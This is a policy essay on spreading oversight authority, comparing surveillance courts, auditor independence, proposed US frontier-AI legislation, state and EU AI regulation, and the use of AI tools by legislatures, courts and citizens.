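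Polycentric oversight spreads authority among many centres, such as national regulators, states, courts and professional bodies. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue for a federal version, with checks among the people, the state, businesses and AI systems. They count some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" because these systems already make important decisions with little human involvement, though they don't claim that AI is a person. Their case for spreading authority doesn't depend on that label, but it does depend on the centres having real duties. Control of Flock's number-plate cameras, for example, is also spread among many owners, none of whom has to stop another's abuse.

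Institutionalised distrust is an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by planning for untrustworthy officials. Elections, courts and limited terms all assume that people in power may behave badly. Applied to the people who oversee AI, the idea leads to six principles:

- Justification: whoever sets up human oversight must give reasons for it and evidence that it works.
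- Periodical mandates: auditors and overseers serve for limited periods, so that they have less time to grow close to those they watch.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, in case one is corrupt or mistaken.
- Limited competence: each body has a defined task and cannot extend its own powers.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can challenge decisions in court or through an appeal.
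- Transparency: outsiders can see how the oversight works.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on after two years is harder to capture, but may leave just as she begins to understand the system. The number of people who make a decision also matters. Under the EU's AI Act, at least two people must usually confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Requiring two people makes it harder for a corrupt officer to act alone, but if one of them is mistaken, the other can't outvote him. A majority of three could outvote a mistaken member, but could also outvote one who had noticed something wrong.

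### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the monitor

These designs offer no protection if one person controls every monitor's career. Staggered terms can slow a takeover. If five board members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a new president needs about three years to appoint a majority, but a president who can also dismiss members at will can do it in a day.

In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it very hard to protect a watchdog inside the executive branch, as the removals since January 2025 had already suggested. Congress can still place some monitoring elsewhere, such as in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO's head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress. The GAO can publish findings that embarrass a president, but it cannot punish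 anyone, and if Congress gave it the power to impose penalties, *Slaughter* might apply to it too.

Whoever funds a watchdog can weaken it without dismissing anyone. An agency that pays for its own inspector can cut the inspector's staff, and a company that pays its auditor can hire someone else next year. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a different way of auditing factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit,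 and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment is some of the best evidence that auditors become more honest when the companies they inspect no longer choose and pay them. But it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model.

A person under secret surveillance needs a way to complain without first proving that it happened. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts complaints from anyone who believes an agency may have spied on them unlawfully, whereas American courts ask for more evidence of harm, as they did in *Laird v. Tatum*. The tribunal can investigate in secret and order an agency to destroy records. But someone who loses usually learns only that the tribunal found nothing in their favour, which could mean that no surveillance took place or that it was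 lawful.

Expiry dates force a legislature to decide again, when it may know more. They work best if the power ends when nobody renews it, unlike the collection of messages under Section 702, which has continued after the law expired. But frequent deadlines can make renewal routine, or give the executive a chance to demand it during a crisis.

Whistleblowers need protection from punishment and a way to report to someone with authority. Lawmakers often treat these two needs as one. A law against retaliation helps an engineer who has been dismissed, but it won't stop the practice she reported unless the person who receives her report can investigate it. That person should also work for a different employer than the person she is accusing.

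### The surveillance court and the double lock

Two long-running systems require a judge's approval for secret surveillance. Congress created one of them, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), in 1978. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts for terms of up to seven years. The government generally has to convince one of these judges before it can spy on a suspected foreign agent in the United States. Usually only the government's lawyers appear, but since 2015 the court has been able to call on outside lawyers, who can argue against the government when a case raises new legal questions.

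Between 1979 and 2012 the court refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied that these figures counted only final applications. Over three months, the court had recorded what happened before that stage and found that 24.4% of requests changed substantially because of its questions or decisions.

The federal courts now publish more detail. In 2018 the FISC granted 985 of 1,318 applications unchanged (about 75%), modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 completely (2.3%). Reporters could fairly say either that the court approved 98% of applications at least in part or that it intervened in a quarter of them.

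Neither percentage covers the court's largest responsibility. Under Section 702, the court approves the rules for choosing and handling targets, usually once a year, but not the individual targets. The approval rate therefore leaves out hundreds of thousands of people under surveillance.

Britain's "double lock" dates from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It works like this for most of the intrusive warrants that the intelligence agencies need:

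1. An agency applies to a minister, who decides whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate.
2. A judicial commissioner, who has held senior judicial office, reviews the minister's decision. The warrant takes effect only if the commissioner approves.
3. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide.
4. In an emergency, the minister can issue a warrant immediately, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the surveillance must stop.

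The minister answers to Parliament, and the commissioner has a judge's independence. The prime minister appoints commissioners on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister, for renewable three-year terms. The Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants, pays for the commissioners' staff and offices. The commissioners' annual reports show that outright refusals are rare in Britain too.

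The main risk is that two people will review a warrant less carefully than one would. A home secretary with thirty warrants to sign may reason that a judge will look at each one, while the judge may hesitate to second-guess an elected minister on national security. Commissioners must also apply the principles of judicial review, which concern whether a decision was lawful, and critics feared that they would defer to ministers on whether it was right. Since the Act also requires commissioners to consider necessity and proportionality, how much they defer is largely up to them.

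### What a high approval rate can mean

A court that approves nearly every request may be careless, or it may be so strict that officials don't file weak ones. Suppose officials consider 1,000 requests, of which 900 are justified. If they expect the court to reject unjustified requests, they may drop most of the other 100 before filing, and even a strict court would then approve nearly all the requests it receives.

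| | Strict court | Lenient court |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified requests that officials consider | 100 | 100 |
| Unjustified requests that they file | 5 | 100 |
| Requests the court refuses | 4 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Unjustified requests the court approves | 1 | 96 |

The two courts have the same approval rate, although the lenient one approves 96 times as many unjustified requests. Counting modifications helps a little, but a court can change many minor details and still miss a serious problem. The only good way to distinguish the two courts is to examine what they approved.

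The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, after the monitoring had taken place. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved all four applications. In 2019 the inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in them, including the omission of facts that weakened the case against Page. The judges could not notice facts that the FBI had left out, and nobody represented Page before the court.

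The inspector general's office then audited 29 other surveillance applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported claims. The Justice Department later concluded that only two of the errors were material, so the audit does not show that most of this surveillance was unjustified. Still, a judge's approval is weak evidence that an application is accurate when the judge sees only one side's account. An inspector general with access to the FBI's files discovered these problems, but the president can dismiss his successors.

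Rahman's secret tests could directly measure how carefully a court reviews surveillance applications. An independent body could occasionally submit an application with a serious flaw, then withdraw it before any surveillance began. Judges might object, and someone would have to make sure that no real suspect appeared in the test applications. A less intrusive method would be to check a random sample of approved applications against the original files every year.

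### Federal auditors for AI companies

American lawmakers now have to decide how to divide oversight of AI companies. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would require large developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits.

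Each developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body with a federal licence, to continuously assess whether the developer's safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would issue the licences. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would raise CAISI's authorised budget to $100 million a year from the $15 million it now receives. The draft would also bar states for three years from passing or enforcing their own laws on how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI.

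Trahan and Obernolte turned part of this draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. It was still in committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis has gone slightly further. The House science committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

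The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows several changes from the June draft.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the verifiers? | CAISI, whose director the commerce secretary appoints | A new under secretary, whom the commerce secretary appoints |
| Who must hire one? | Every large developer | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
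| Who can enforce the rules? | The US attorney general and state attorneys general | The same, if the states opt in |
| How long do the limits on state law last? | Three years | The summary gives no end date |
| Who checks the verifiers' independence? | CAISI, through licensing | The under secretary, with a yearly GAO report |

The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would receive every order. These are good protections against a secretary who wants to punish a company, because the orders expire by default and the company does not have to prove its innocence.

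They protect less well against a secretary who does not want to act. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could decline to act. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a leading model on those grounds. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who appoints the official who licenses the verifiers. A president who wanted to protect a favoured company, or threaten a disfavoured one, could therefore influence both the verifiers and the body that receives their warnings.

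State attorneys general are the main check on this influence. Voters elect them in 43 states, and a president cannot dismiss any of them. Under both versions they could receive safety reports and sue for penalties. Trahan's office says that, with several enforcers, the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". But these enforcers would mostly read the same reports from the same verifiers, so if a verifier missed a danger, the federal government and every state might miss it too.

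The verifiers would also have a conflict of interest, because each developer would choose its own verifier. Licensing would exclude incompetent firms, but a developer could still look for the most lenient of the rest. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the government could reduce this conflict by collecting fees from developers into a central fund that pays the verifiers, assigning licensed verifiers by lottery, and having a second verifier repeat part of the work. If there are only three competent verifiers, a lottery will add little independence, but the central fund would still stop a developer from rewarding a favourable report.

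The sponsors have made less progress on whistleblowers. The June draft would have banned retaliation against them. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious omission when a verifier depends on employees to learn where to look. Congress could fix it by letting employees report to either the under secretary or a state attorney general, so that no single official could suppress a complaint.

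### The states and the European Commission

Three states had already passed their own laws. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and it protects employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar rules and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. According to DLA Piper, it is the only one of the three laws that requires outside audits.

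The June draft would have turned these laws into national standards. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a similar proposal that OpenAI published two days before the draft. Under this proposal, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism," Congress would copy the state laws and then stop the states from passing others. OpenAI could reasonably prefer a single set of rules, even a strict one. It would also need to persuade only one legislature if it later wanted to weaken them.

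The European Union has gone further towards a single regulator for the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore controls access, judgement and consequences. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

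The maximum European penalty is 3% of revenue, or $150 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation could exceed the European maximum after 150 days. Both are upper limits, and a regulator that never imposes them has little effect.

A single European regulator can pool expertise that most member states lack. Its typical failure would be to give in to pressure, for example if the United States threatened tariffs over a fine on an American company. Twenty-seven national regulators would be harder to pressure at once, but a company might move to the most lenient country. Europe has some experience of this with its privacy law, under which Ireland supervises many large American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Regulators elsewhere have repeatedly complained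 that Ireland was slow.

### One regulator or several

President Trump has demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI in place of 50 state systems, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). He followed with an executive order in December 2025, but a president cannot cancel state laws by decree, and Jung thinks Congress can do so only through a compromise between the parties. Congress's last attempt failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026).

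Uniform rules have advantages. A model is the same in Texas as in Illinois, so requiring 50 different safety plans for it would greatly burden a company without making anyone much safer. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork". Expertise is also scarce. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, CAISI's present budget would pay for 30. Divided equally among the 50 states, the same money would give each $300,000, not enough to hire one.

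State lawmakers answer that they acted while Congress did not. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that they fear being unable to reduce the technology's worst effects. The federal bills support their argument, because they borrow heavily from California, New York and Illinois. If Congress had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, Illinois could not have tried compulsory audits, and Congress would have fewer examples to copy the next time the technology changed.

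Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal plan so far for the safety of leading models, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it blocks too many state laws. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Both objections are stronger against a weak federal law than a strong one. If the government enforced demanding federal rules, losing the state laws would matter much less.

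Congress could set a national minimum, build one expert testing centre and let the states both enforce the minimum and add to it. Trahan's office compares the June draft to the Clean Air Act, but that law generally lets states set stricter limits on factory pollution. The federal AI bills would let states enforce the rules but not set stricter ones for the same risks. This restriction keeps costs down, but if the national standard is too low, no state can show that a higher one works. The three-year limit in the June draft was one of its better features because an expiry date makes that mistake easier to correct.

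How many bodies should be able to act alone depends on whether it is worse to miss a violation or to pursue an innocent party. Suppose each enforcer has a 50% chance of acting on a real violation and a 2% chance of wrongly suing an innocent company, independently of the others. One enforcer would miss half of violations. Five would miss only about 3%, but the chance that an innocent company faces at least one lawsuit would rise to almost 10%. A large company can afford to defend itself in court, and a missed danger could harm thousands of people, so several enforcers make sense. The same arrangement would be bad for Anna, who could lose her career before anyone hears her appeal.

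### AI tools for legislatures, courts and citizens

Overseers can also use AI, which could save them a great deal of work. If an agency's staff make a million database searches a year and a person needs ten minutes to review each one, the full review would take about 167,000 hours, or nearly 100 full-time staff. No parliamentary committee has that many people for one agency. If software could review each search for five cents, the total would be $50,000, and the committee's staff could spend their time on the few hundred searches that looked most suspicious.

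Access remains the main obstacle, since the agency could send the committee incomplete logs or classify the important parts. A legislature should therefore pass a law requiring the agency to send it the logs continuously and in full before it buys any software to read them. It should also buy a different model from the agency's, and its specialists should be able to test the software with planted cases. Staff with security clearances would still have to investigate what the software flagged, and ministers might refuse to answer their questions.

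Judges could use AI to hear the other side of a case. The FISC calls on outside lawyers in only a small share of cases, but software could challenge every application. It could compare each factual claim with the FBI's own file and list those without support, the kind of error the inspector general found in all 25 files he checked. One failure in the Page case would have been harder to catch, because an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email so that it said Page had not been a source for another agency. He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Software that read only the altered copy would have found that it supported the application, so the court would have needed the original from the other agency to catch the lie.

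A judge who receives a confident summary from software may also read less of the file. A tool that lists objections for the judge to investigate is safer than one that recommends a decision, because false reassurance may end the inquiry, while the judge only loses some time checking a false objection. With either tool, the suspect would still have no lawyer, and the software could not ask Page whether the FBI's story is true.

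Citizens can use AI to compare public records, draft requests for information and prepare complaints. This should help people like Anna, who cannot afford a lawyer and may not know which tribunal to approach. But it could also make complaints less informative. Legislators can believe a complainant partly because complaining takes effort, as Lupia and McCubbins argued, and AI removes much of that effort. A tribunal might receive 1,000 complaints a year, of which 200 are justified. If AI raises the total to 20,000 and the number of justified complaints to 400, the justified share falls from one in five to one in 50.

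The tribunal could sort complaints with its own software, but it might wrongly dismiss people whom no human had heard. Charging a fee would also reduce the number of complaints, but it would mainly deter the poor. It would be better to ask for details that a real victim can easily provide and that are hard to invent, such as the date of a suspension or the reference number of a decision. People under secret surveillance have no such details. An inspector who takes random samples from the agency's logs would help them more than any tool for writing complaints.
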